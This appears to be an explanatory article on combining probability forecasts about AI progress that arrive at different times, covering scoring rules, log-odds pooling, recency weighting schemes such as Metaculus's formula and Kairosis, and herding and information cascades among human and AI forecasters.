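# Combining Many AI Forecasts of AI Progress When They Arrive at Different Times

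## Pooling forecasts that arrive one after another

Forecast aggregation is the practice of combining several forecasts of the same event into one. Statisticians have worked on it since the 1960s, often assuming a small panel of experts who all answer at about the same time. On online forecasting platforms, hundreds of people answer the same question whenever they like over weeks or months, and the platform shows a running summary of their answers. AI systems now answer such questions too, and querying them is cheap, so anyone who wonders whether AI will pass some milestone by 2028 can collect hundreds of forecasts. Those forecasts will have different dates, come from different versions of different models, and draw on different news. A careless method of combining them gives a result that depends on who happened to answer last, which has no bearing on whether AI will pass the milestone.

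A *forecaster* is a person or a single AI configuration that gives a probability. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI forecaster by its model version, prompt and the information it receives, so the same model with and without a news search counts as two forecasters. A *run* is one forecast from an AI forecaster, and repeated runs on the same question can differ. The *pool* is the set of forecasts on one question, and the *aggregate* is the single probability calculated from the pool.

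### Probability forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely the answer to a question is to be Yes. The question needs written criteria and a date so that someone can later declare the answer Yes or No, which is called the question's resolution. The platform Metaculus, for example, asked whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before March 15, 2026. Good criteria are hard to write, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters.

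Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define forecasting as reporting a probability given the information available strictly before some moment. The *information date* of a forecast is the date of the latest evidence behind it, which can be much earlier than the date of submission. A language model without a search tool has no information from after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, even if it makes the forecast much later.

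The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. It penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score, which can never be worse than 1 on a single question. Based on the figures in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

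Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. A reward equal to the probability placed on the outcome lacks this property. For example, someone who correctly believes that a fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six can expect a reward of 0.72 for saying so and 0.80 for saying 5%. Under the log score, the honest answer scores better, with an expected −0.45 against −0.54. Properness also matters for aggregation, because a pooling rule tuned against an improper score will produce exaggerated forecasts.

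A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. To measure calibration, Peng and colleagues sort forecasts into ten bins, compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of Yes outcomes, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Forecasts can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. About 33% of the yes/no questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 33% to all of them would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.22.

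### Mean, median and log-odds mean

Suppose five forecasters put an event at 2%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 19.4% and the median, the middle value, is 15%. To find the log-odds mean, we convert each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 for 50%, −1.39 for 20% and −3.89 for 2%. The average of the five log-odds is −1.84, which converts back to a probability of 13.7%.

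Now let the lowest forecaster drop from 2% to 0.1%.

| Pool | Arithmetic mean | Median | Log-odds mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% | 19.4% | 15% | 13.7% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% | 19.0% | 15% | 8.0% |

The mean barely changes and the median does not move, but the log-odds mean falls by more than a third. On the log-odds scale, a drop from 2% to 0.1% is about as large as a drop from 50% to 5%. This sensitivity helps if the outlier reflects real information, but hurts if it comes from a language model that misread the question. A single forecast of exactly 0% would make the log-odds mean 0%, so anyone who uses it needs a limit on extreme forecasts. Metaculus, for example, only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions.

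*LLM-Prior* (2025), a paper on getting probability distributions from language models, favours the logarithmic pool because it is *externally Bayesian*. This means that when everyone receives the same new evidence, pooling and then updating gives the same answer as updating and then pooling. For a yes/no question, the logarithmic pool is the log-odds mean, weighted or unweighted. If two forecasters start at 20% and 60%, and news arrives that is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not, Bayes' rule moves them to 42.9% and 81.8%. With the log-odds mean, the final forecast is 64.8% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, it is 66.7% if one pools first and 62.3% if one updates first.

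That advantage comes with a drawback, which *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes. If A and B cannot both happen, the probability of "A or B" should be the same whether one pools it directly or pools A and B separately and adds the results. The arithmetic mean meets this condition and the logarithmic pool does not. The problem arises readily in forecasts of dates. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone 10% for 2027 and 10% for 2028, and another gives 40% and 10%. The log-odds means for the two years add up to 31.4%, while the log-odds mean for "by the end of 2028" is 33.3%. The arithmetic mean gives 35% both ways. No formula that draws on more than one forecaster can meet this condition and also keep the earlier advantage. Some statisticians have replied that nobody should expect it to, since a group's aggregate is not the belief of any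 one person. The gap in this example is small enough to tolerate, but it can embarrass someone who publishes a table of yearly probabilities next to a cumulative one.

### Machine forecasters and their record

Most AI forecasters are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, inside a program that feeds them search results and instructions. Metaculus runs dozens of simple ones for comparison. Each one generally searches the internet, gives the model a prompt of about thirty lines, collects five probabilities and submits an aggregate. Before giving a probability, the model is instructed to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes.

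Other teams vary in how much they build around the model. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe an xAI entry that averaged eight forecasts from one model with search tools. The startup Cassi used a pipeline that wrote its own sub-questions, filtered the search results and combined several models. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, after five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5% to 10%.

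Such agreement is no evidence of accuracy on a question that resolves in 2040. Measuring accuracy requires resolved questions, and the usual standard of comparison is *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with them. In early 2026 the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, roughly a year of AI progress at the rate of that time. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July the difference between superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind was no longer statistically significant. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, which means that equally good forecasters would often differ by that much through luck alone.

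The human side of that comparison dates from 2024. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters for paying clients, objects that the superforecasters answered largely alone and with minimal updating. It also objects that the institute compares AI systems that improve every few months with a fixed human baseline. The institute lists the baseline's age among its own caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. A different complaint concerns the questions that ForecastBench draws from prediction markets, where forecasters could see the market price. Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of August 11 and found that none, including the superforecasters, clearly beat the price they were shown.

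Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by giving the same questions to professional forecasters and to bots within the same few days. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots, pooled as a team, trailed the professionals by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports gaps of 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, neither statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both, an AI system came third in spring. Partway through the summer round, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with the company behind the system that came third in spring.

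So on questions that resolve within months, the best bots and the best human forecasters now perform too similarly to tell apart. Pooling more bots made the combined forecast worse, though. Wilson's pool of all 274 scored −12 against the professionals, which on a yes/no question means giving the true outcome about 11% less probability than they did. The bots' record also may not extend to questions about AI itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, within the year.

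### Four ways arrival order misleads

*Arrival order* is the sequence in which forecasts enter the pool. The most familiar problem with it is that old forecasts stay in the pool after new evidence appears. On Metaculus, a forecast stands until its author changes or withdraws it. Suppose ten forecasters put a milestone at 20% in March, a striking result appears in June, and three of them change their forecasts to 60%. The mean is now 32%, and the median is still 20%. The other seven probably have not looked at the question since March, but they may have considered the result and kept their forecasts, and the pool records both cases in the same way. To reduce this problem, Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight in its community prediction, a weighted median of everyone's standing forecasts.

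A late batch can do the opposite and swamp the pool. This happens easily with AI but rarely with people, who give one answer at a time. If ten forecasters stand at 30% and someone adds forty runs from a single AI configuration, all near 60%, the mean jumps to 54% and the median to 60%. Averaging the forty runs first and counting them as one forecaster gives a mean of 33% and a median of 30%. The Metaculus bots do this with their five runs, and xAI did it with its eight. Anyone pooling forecasts from a spreadsheet of raw model outputs has to add this step themselves.

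Later forecasters may also copy earlier ones, so that pooling their answers counts the first few more than once. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens, to keep the earliest forecasts from anchoring later ones. AI systems with a search tool can find published forecasts and market prices even when no one intends them to. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

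Last, a change of model can be mistaken for news. Suppose an AI forecaster has put a milestone at 30% all month, and then its owner switches to a newer model that gives 45% on the same evidence. The forecast rises even though nothing has happened. Such switches are not rare. Metaculus lets outside teams change models and prompts in the middle of a season, though it keeps its own bots fixed. Changing only a model's reasoning setting can also matter. In spring 2026, the Metaculus bot that used GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting averaged 11.3 points against the other in-house bots, while the bot that used the same model at the standard setting averaged 4.6.

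An example in Metaculus's help pages shows how an aggregate can move without anyone changing their forecast. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day at 20%, and the median drops to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it drops to 50%. Someone who saw only the chart would look for bad news to explain the drops. Replacing one model version with another can move the aggregate in the same way, because one forecaster withdraws as another joins.

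### The shuffle test

Some pooling rules depend on arrival order by construction. Consider a dashboard that stores only its current value and, whenever a forecast comes in, moves halfway towards it:

new value = ½ × old value + ½ × new forecast

If a dashboard averages each new forecast with the figure it already shows, the result depends on the order in which forecasts arrive. When forecasts of 20%, 40% and 60% arrive in that order, the dashboard shows 20%, then 30%, then 45%. In reverse order, it shows 60%, then 50%, then 35%. The plain mean is 40% in either order. The rule gives half the weight to the last forecast and a quarter to each of the others. With more forecasts, the weights keep halving going back in time, a pattern known as exponential decay. Order matters much more when similar forecasts arrive in batches. Ten forecasts of 30% followed by four of 60% leave the dashboard at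 about 58%, but if the four come first, it ends at about 30%.

Later forecasts often draw on more information, which is a reason to give them more weight, but the rule does so even when they don't. If all three forecasters had read the same newspaper on the same morning, the pooled forecast would still be 35% or 45% depending on the order in which they submitted their forecasts. If the last forecast came from a language model with a spring training cutoff and no search tool, the forecast with the oldest information would get half the weight.

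One way to test a pooling rule is to shuffle the order in which the forecasts were submitted, keep each forecast's probability and information date the same, and recompute the aggregate, which should not change. A rule can pass this test and still favour fresh information. For example, suppose forecasts of 20%, 40% and 60% rest on evidence up to January, March and June respectively. A rule that gives half the weight to the forecast with the newest evidence and a quarter to each of the others produces 45% in every order of submission. For the same reason, a rule that keeps only each forecaster's latest forecast should use information dates to decide which is latest.

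Bayesian updating on independent pieces of evidence passes the test, and the reason is simple arithmetic. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable that evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. On the log-odds scale the multiplication becomes addition:

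log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(likelihood ratio)

Each report's evidence can be added to a forecast's log-odds, which is why *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes log-odds as units of the strength of evidence. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, the order of the reports does not change the final probability. If a forecast starts at 20% and three reports arrive with likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and ¼, the probability goes to 42.9%, then 60%, then 27.3%. In reverse order, it goes to 5.9%, then 11.1%, then 27.3%.

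The calculation needs the reports to be *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the event happens, reading one report doesn't help us predict what another will contain. Two articles based on the same press release fail this condition. A Bayesian who correctly discounts the second article after reading the first will reach the same answer in either order. Multiplying in both ratios at full strength gives an answer that is too extreme, but that answer is also the same in either order. A rule can therefore pass the shuffle test and still be wrong. For example, the plain mean passes even though it gives forty runs of one model more weight than ten people. The test also misses copying, because shuffling only reorders the forecasts people made and can't show what they would have forecast if they had answered first.

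The test also doesn't show how far we should update when the forecasters in a pool agree. Suppose three forecasters all start at 50% and end at 60%. If each found an independent piece of evidence, the combined evidence justifies 77%. If all three read the same article, the right answer is 60%. The log-odds mean gives 60% in both cases.

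## Giving recent forecasts more weight

Forecasters in tournaments often answer a question once and do not return to it for weeks, if at all. In *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a Metaculus employee imagines ten very good forecasters who meet for a single afternoon. Their forecast might beat that of a 200-person crowd, but the crowd may be more accurate over the next two years because some of its members keep updating.

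Organizers can pay people to return and update their forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 tournament in which 547 people earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts. Where possible, three of the five had to update earlier ones. Most organizers can't count on such regular updates, so they give old forecasts less weight.

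### Decay and cutoffs

The usual method is exponential decay:

weight = 2^(−age / half-life)

The half-life is the age at which a forecast counts half as much as a new one. If it is five days, a new forecast has a weight of 1, a five-day-old forecast 0.5, a ten-day-old forecast 0.25 and a month-old forecast 0.016. To get the aggregate, we multiply each forecast by its weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight. The same weights work in a median or a log-odds mean. Each weight depends only on the forecast's age. The dashboard in the shuffle test also used exponential decay, but it halved the weights with every new arrival, so a busy morning could leave the previous day's forecasts with almost no weight.

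*Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025) gives a reason for using exponential decay. Suppose that events that make earlier forecasts obsolete happen independently and at a constant rate, once every 60 days on average. The chance that none has happened in the *t* days since a forecast was made is then e^(−*t*/60), which halves about every 42 days. Weighting each forecast by the chance that it is still current therefore gives exponential decay with that half-life.

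A simpler method is to keep only the newest forecasts, such as the most recent 20%. It requires only the order of the forecasts, not their dates. But it drops 80% of the pool even if nothing has happened since the question opened, and if no one has submitted a forecast for a year, it treats year-old forecasts as recent.

### The Good Judgment Project

Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, tested decay, which gives older forecasts less weight, in a year-long study with more than 2,000 forecasters, from graduate students to political science faculty. Each person answered dozens of questions about international politics, such as who would win an election in Russia, and could revise an answer at any time. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to training in probability, training in scenario analysis or no training. They also randomly assigned them to work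 alone, work alone but see the spread of others' forecasts, trade in a prediction market, or join a team of 15 to 20 who explained their reasoning to each other.

The researchers calculated a Brier score for each day a question was open, averaged the daily scores for each question, and then averaged across questions. An aggregate had to be accurate the whole time a question was open to score well, so stale forecasts hurt its score.

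For forecasters who did not trade in markets, Ungar and colleagues compared a plain mean with versions that added one of three adjustments or all of them. The first adjustment gave more weight to people who did well on tests of reasoning, numeracy and political knowledge. The second used exponential decay to give older forecasts less weight, and the third moved the final average away from 50%. The third helped most, decay came second, and the test-based weights helped least. The paper plots the errors instead of listing them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of any gain. A plain average of the teams' forecasts did worse than the prediction markets, but an average with all the adjustments did better than the markets.

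In most of Ungar and colleagues' tests, the best time constant for the decay in a forecast's weight was "a couple days". A time constant is normally the time a weight takes to fall to 37% of its initial value, so two days corresponds to a half-life of 1.4 days, and a week-old forecast would count for 3% as much as a new one. The researchers did not use only the current day's forecasts, because on some days too few people made one.

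I would not copy that number.

The 2012 paper's questions were mostly about elections and similar events, which become easier to predict as they approach, so a forecast could be badly out of date within days. A question about AI in 2028 may go weeks without news that would change a forecast as much. The paper also doesn't describe using a separate set of questions to choose the constant, although it reports that the results did not depend much on the exact settings.

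### Recency against crowd size

Discounting old forecasts makes the combined forecast noisier, because individual errors cancel less when fewer forecasts count. Suppose that one forecast arrives each day and that the forecasters' errors are independent. The weighted mean is then about as steady as a plain mean of 29 forecasts if the half-life is ten days, but only six if it is two days. (These figures are the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights.) A short half-life improves the combined forecast only if the evidence changes fast enough to make up for the extra noise.

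*The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) studies this trade-off with two sets of forecasts. In the first, from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition that Benjamin and colleagues describe, amateurs forecast political events weeks or months ahead. The second, from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, covers a few economic indicators, in some cases several years ahead. Himmelstein and colleagues expect forecasts to get more accurate as the resolution date approaches. According to Hassoun and colleagues, the paper suggests either making weights decay exponentially with age or keeping the newest 20% of forecasts.

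Benjamin and colleagues used both methods in their system, SAGE, which kept the newest 40% of the human forecasts on each question and then applied exponential decay to those. Over 398 questions, its best aggregate scored 0.307, against 0.340 for the best aggregate in a control group, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2. Recency may have had little to do with the difference. The two groups had different forecasters, and SAGE also used statistical models. In hindsight, the researchers said their best formula stood out for how little it pushed forecasts towards 0 or 1.

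Later work tended to take decay for granted. For example, *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020), which used forecasts from a hybrid competition of this kind, included decay in even its simplest baseline, an otherwise unweighted average, so we can't tell from its comparisons whether decay helps.

### Kairosis and the moment the evidence changed

Hassoun and colleagues did include a version without decay, and their results are less flattering to it. Their own method, Kairosis, looks for the point at which the forecasts themselves changed. It puts the forecasts in order of submission and treats every gap between them as a possible site of the latest change. For a pool of *R* forecasts, the probability that the latest change came just after forecast *r* is proportional to

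P(forecasts up to *r*) × P(forecasts after *r*) × *p*(1 − *p*)^(*R* − *r*)

Here *p* is the chance of a change between one forecast and the next, set at 1 in 10. To calculate the first two terms, the forecasts are sorted into five equal bins, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Each term is large when the forecasts on its side of the gap fall into only a few bins. A gap that separates a cluster around 30% from a cluster around 70% therefore gets a high probability. The weight of a forecast is the probability that the latest change came before it, and the aggregate is the weighted median.

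In a simulated example with three possible change points, the probabilities are 0.5%, 95.9% and 3.7%. Forecasts from before the second point get almost no weight, those between the second and third get about 0.96, and those after the third get the full weight of 1. When no gap stands out, the weights stay close to ordinary exponential decay.

The paper also applies the method to a 2017 Metaculus question on whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. As of October 2017, the method gives forecasts made after early August weights of 0.8 to 1, and earlier ones less than 0.25. The change coincided with news that Trump's campaign had handed over documents about suspected Russian collusion to a Senate committee, although the paper can't show that the news caused it.

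They then compared four weightings on 650 Metaculus questions, which had been open for 145 days and received 893 forecasts on average. These are the Brier scores, averaged over an early, a middle and a late date on each question:

| Weighting | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.140 |
| Newest 20% | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | 0.149 |

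Kairosis did best. It reduced the plain median's error by an average of 6% per question, more than six times the reported uncertainty in that figure. Exponential decay did worse than no weighting.

That last result is stronger evidence against the decay rate used than against decay in general. Each forecast's weight fell by 10% whenever a newer one arrived, so it halved about every seven forecasts, on questions that received hundreds. Nearly all the weight therefore went to the last few dozen forecasts. With slower decay, the weighted median approaches the plain median, so some slower rate would have scored about 0.143 or better.

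Kairosis detects changes in the forecasts, but forecasts can change for reasons other than news. This weakness matters more for AI forecasts. Hassoun and colleagues show four questions on which their method followed the crowd in the wrong direction. Their data also did not identify the forecasters, so someone who submitted ten forecasts counted ten times.

### Metaculus's formula

Metaculus avoids that problem by keeping only each person's latest forecast. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, it numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and takes a weighted median. Forecast number *n* gets a weight proportional to

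e^√*n*

On a question with 100 forecasters, the ten who forecast most recently have 43% of the total weight, and the most recent 13 have a majority. If those 13 agree on a new figure, it becomes the community prediction regardless of the other 87 forecasts. With 400 forecasters, the most recent 26 have a majority. The number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of forecasters, so a large crowd's prediction can respond to news before most of its members update their forecasts.

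The formula does not use a forecast's age in days, as the Metaculus employee's analysis also points out. Thirteen forecasts that arrive within an hour can therefore outweigh 87 from the day before. If nobody forecasts on a question for a year, its weights stay the same. Metaculus handles old forecasts separately, by default withdrawing each one after 10% of the question's lifetime, or about 73 days on a two-year question, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. Reaffirming means submitting the same number again, which distinguishes people who have reconsidered a question from those who have forgotten it. Metaculus also excludes bots from the community prediction by default.

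### Dating a machine's forecast

A person who submits a forecast today has probably thought about the question recently. But a script can submit a thousand forecasts today from a model that has seen no news since its training cutoff, and the submission date is then just the date someone ran the script. For AI forecasters, the decay formula should therefore measure a forecast's age from its information date, which also lets the rule pass the shuffle test.

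For a forecaster with a search tool, the date of the search is a reasonable substitute. Finding no news of a milestone is also evidence, if the search was good enough to find such news. Saving the search results with each forecast makes it possible to check whether it was.

Rerunning every AI forecaster on the same day, with a fresh search, is even better than decay. The forecasts then have about the same information date, so they get equal weight and need no decay. A rerun also accounts for the time left before a deadline, which decay does not. At the $8 that Scott Alexander paid for a forecast from a commercial system, rerunning twenty such systems would cost only $160. Decay is still useful for forecasts that nobody can refresh, such as those from people who have left the platform or from retired models.

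Rerunning helps only if the forecasters use the new evidence properly. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* with 1,613 pairs, each with a Metaculus question and a later news item. They asked each model for a forecast as of the question's opening date, then for another with the news item in the prompt, and compared the change with the Metaculus community's over the same period. The models often moved in the right direction but usually not far enough.

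That may not hold for current systems. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and each saw only a short news snippet, while the human forecasters could read whatever they liked. Metaculus's usual bot tournaments would not settle this, because Metaculus requires bots to update their forecasts only in a smaller series called Market Pulse. Anyone who runs a pool can do a rough check by rerunning it before and after a major announcement.

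### Forty runs in one day

Suppose that twenty forecasters put a milestone at 30% ten days ago. Today someone adds forty runs of a single model, all at 60%. With a half-life of five days, each old forecast has a weight of 0.25, so the twenty together have a weight of 5. The runs have a weight of 40. The weighted mean is

(5 × 30% + 40 × 60%) / 45 = 56.7%

If the forty runs count as one forecaster, their combined weight is 1, and the mean is (5 × 30% + 1 × 60%) / 6 = 35%.

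| | No decay | Five-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Forty runs count as forty forecasters | 50% | 57% |
| Forty runs count as one forecaster | 31% | 35% |

Decay makes the effect of many recent runs of the same model worse, because it reduces the weight of the only forecasts that could balance them. Other recency rules do no better. Keeping the newest 20% of forecasts leaves twelve runs of the same model and gives a combined forecast of 60%. Kairosis, with its published settings, assigns a probability of almost 90% to the latest change having come exactly where the runs begin, and also gives 60%.

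Merging the runs loses very little. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether company takeovers will go through by taking the median of five runs. It cites an earlier finding that five runs give most of the benefit of a larger number. Further runs mostly give a more precise estimate of the same model's forecast.

A single forecaster can still get more weight than one person. In SAGE's best aggregate, a statistical model's forecast counted as much as those of eight average people on questions with a suitable data series, such as oil prices, and as much as those of four on other questions. Benjamin and colleagues based the initial weights on tests with past questions. In the example above, a weight of 8 for the new model would give 48%. That weight could be reasonable if the model has an excellent record, but not just because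 someone ran it many times.

Decay could still be justified if a breakthrough last week made the milestone likely. In that case the new model is right, the twenty old forecasts are wrong, and 35% may be far too slow a response to the news. But we can't tell from the forty runs whether this happened, because a model that is simply more optimistic would produce the same numbers.

If the twenty old forecasters are AI systems, rerunning them shows whether they would change their forecasts. The mean with the new model is 31% if they still forecast 30%, and 55% if they now forecast 55%. If they are people, getting even a few of them to reconsider helps. Suppose five of them reconsider and all move to 55%. The mean is then 37% without decay and 46% with a five-day half-life, which is much closer to the 55% forecast by the people who have seen the news. Decay works well here because the new forecasts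 come from several people who changed their earlier ones.

### Choosing a half-life without hindsight

With enough resolved questions, we can always find a half-life that would have improved past scores. To find out whether it will help in future, we need to choose it on one set of questions and test it on another. *From population norms to personalized trajectories* (2026), which forecasts cognitive decline, tries nine decay rates and keeps the one that best predicts each patient's next test score in a separate validation set. Peng and colleagues similarly learn their pooling weights on data they don't use for scoring.

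For yes/no questions, we should choose the half-life that best predicts the outcome. Choosing the one that best predicts the next forecast would favor agreement with the crowd, even when the crowd is wrong. For each day that an old question was open, we compute the aggregate from the forecasts available by then and score it against the outcome. We average the scores over the days of each question, then over questions. Testing a few candidates is enough, such as half-lives of 5, 20 and 80 days and no decay. The best half-life must then beat no decay on questions that opened after the last training question had resolved.

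A question such as "Will this happen by December 2027?" can resolve early only if the answer is Yes. Someone who collects resolved questions of this kind in mid-2027 will therefore find only events that happened, and will probably conclude that the pooled forecast should follow every late rise in the individual forecasts. To avoid this bias, a question should enter the sample only after its deadline has passed, whatever the outcome.

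For long-range questions about AI, there may be no suitable sample. In that case, before anyone looks at the forecasts, we can write down a guess at how often important news arrives and calculate the half-life from it. If we guess one major development every 60 days, the earlier calculation gives a half-life of 42 days. With that half-life, the aggregate in the flooding example is 31.7%, counting the forty runs as one forecaster. Halving the half-life gives 32.0%, and doubling it gives 31.5%.

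## Forecasts made after seeing other forecasts

Recency weights reduce the influence of old evidence, but they don't correct for forecasters copying each other. When a platform displays its current aggregate, later forecasters can move towards it, which gives the early forecasts extra weight.

Suppose ten people forecast in turn, and each after the first submits the average of their own view and the displayed mean of earlier forecasts. The first person's view gets 35% of the weight in the final mean, and the tenth person's gets 5%. If the first person gives a milestone a 60% chance and the other nine privately think 30%, the final mean is 41%. If nobody had seen the displayed mean, it would have been 33%.

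### Information cascades

Copying earlier forecasts can be reasonable for each forecaster and still make the combined forecast much worse. Suppose a lab is equally likely to reach or miss a milestone this year, and each forecaster has an independent private clue that is right 70% of the time. They announce Yes or No in turn, and everyone hears the earlier announcements.

1. The first forecaster has only one clue and follows it.
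2. If the second forecaster's clue agrees with the first announcement, she repeats it. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out, and we can assume that she follows her own.
3. If the first two both said Yes, the third has two Yes clues to set against his own. Even if his clue says No, one Yes clue is left over, which makes Yes 70% likely. He says Yes whatever his clue is.
4. The fourth forecaster knows this, so she learns nothing from the third announcement. She is in the same position he was in and also says Yes, as does everyone after her.

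Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred people can all give the same answer because of just two clues. With these numbers, the crowd settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If all hundred had announced their own clues, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

Probabilities give more information than a Yes or No, so forecasters who state them can avoid a complete cascade. But the average of their forecasts can still be far from the right answer. Suppose five forecasters with the same kind of clue state probabilities in turn, and each correctly infers the earlier clues from the earlier forecasts. If the clues are Yes, Yes, No, No and No, the forecasts are 70%, 84%, 70%, 50% and 30%. The last forecast uses all five clues and is the right answer, but the mean is 61%, because the first two clues are part of every later forecast. If the three No clues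 come first, the last forecast is still 30%, but the mean is 20%.

In this ideal case, we should use only the last forecast. Real forecasters don't update so exactly, and the pool of forecasts usually has no record of what each of them saw.

### Experiments with people

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested a mild form of influence on 144 students in Zurich. In groups of twelve, the students estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds they saw the group's mean on two questions, everyone's estimates on two others, and nothing on the remaining two. Seeing others' estimates made their answers converge and made them more confident, but it did not significantly reduce the group's error.

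The average student must have become more accurate, though, because of an identity that the paper uses:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the estimates

If the spread, measured as variance, shrinks while the error of the group's mean forecast stays the same, the average individual error must shrink too. For example, if two forecasters say 20% and 60% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the mean forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If both had switched to the mean, the average individual score would have improved to 0.36, but the mean forecast would still have scored 0.36. A test that scores individuals before and after they see the crowd's forecasts can therefore show a gain even if the mean forecast is no more accurate.

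The feedback in Zurich was also a poor guide to the right answer. A few very high first guesses about the number of murders pulled the mean up to 838, while the median was 170 and the true number was 198.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that people needed to hear each other's reasons as well as their numbers. They had students at the University of Pennsylvania make independent estimates, discuss them online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then estimate again. Second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question. These comparisons use individual errors, so some of the gain could come from people moving towards the middle of their group's estimates.

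There is better evidence that discussion can make the pooled estimate more accurate. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, cite earlier experiments in which small groups each agreed on an estimate. The average of those group estimates was more accurate than the average answer from a large crowd of people who had worked alone.

Whether influence helps also depends on the first estimates. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting if their first estimates had a long tail of very high values. A few absurd guesses dominate the mean of such a pool, so it helps if another member is influential enough to pull the group away from them. Without a long tail, unequal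 influence tended to make the group less accurate. Forecasts of dates can have such a tail, since someone may expect a milestone in 2300, but probabilities stop at 100%. Taking the median protects against extreme dates without showing forecasters each other's answers.

### Showing a model the crowd's forecast

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, ran an early test of this kind on language models. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament, three times each. Then they told each model the human median and asked it to adjust its forecast as it saw fit. They mentioned in the prompt that single forecasters rarely beat crowd medians.

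| Brier score | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of first forecast and human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both models improved, but averaging their first forecasts with the human median did significantly better. The models moved further when they started further from the crowd, with a correlation of almost 0.9 between the gap and the size of the move. This correlation doesn't measure what share of the gap they closed. If they had always moved exactly halfway, the last two rows would be the same.

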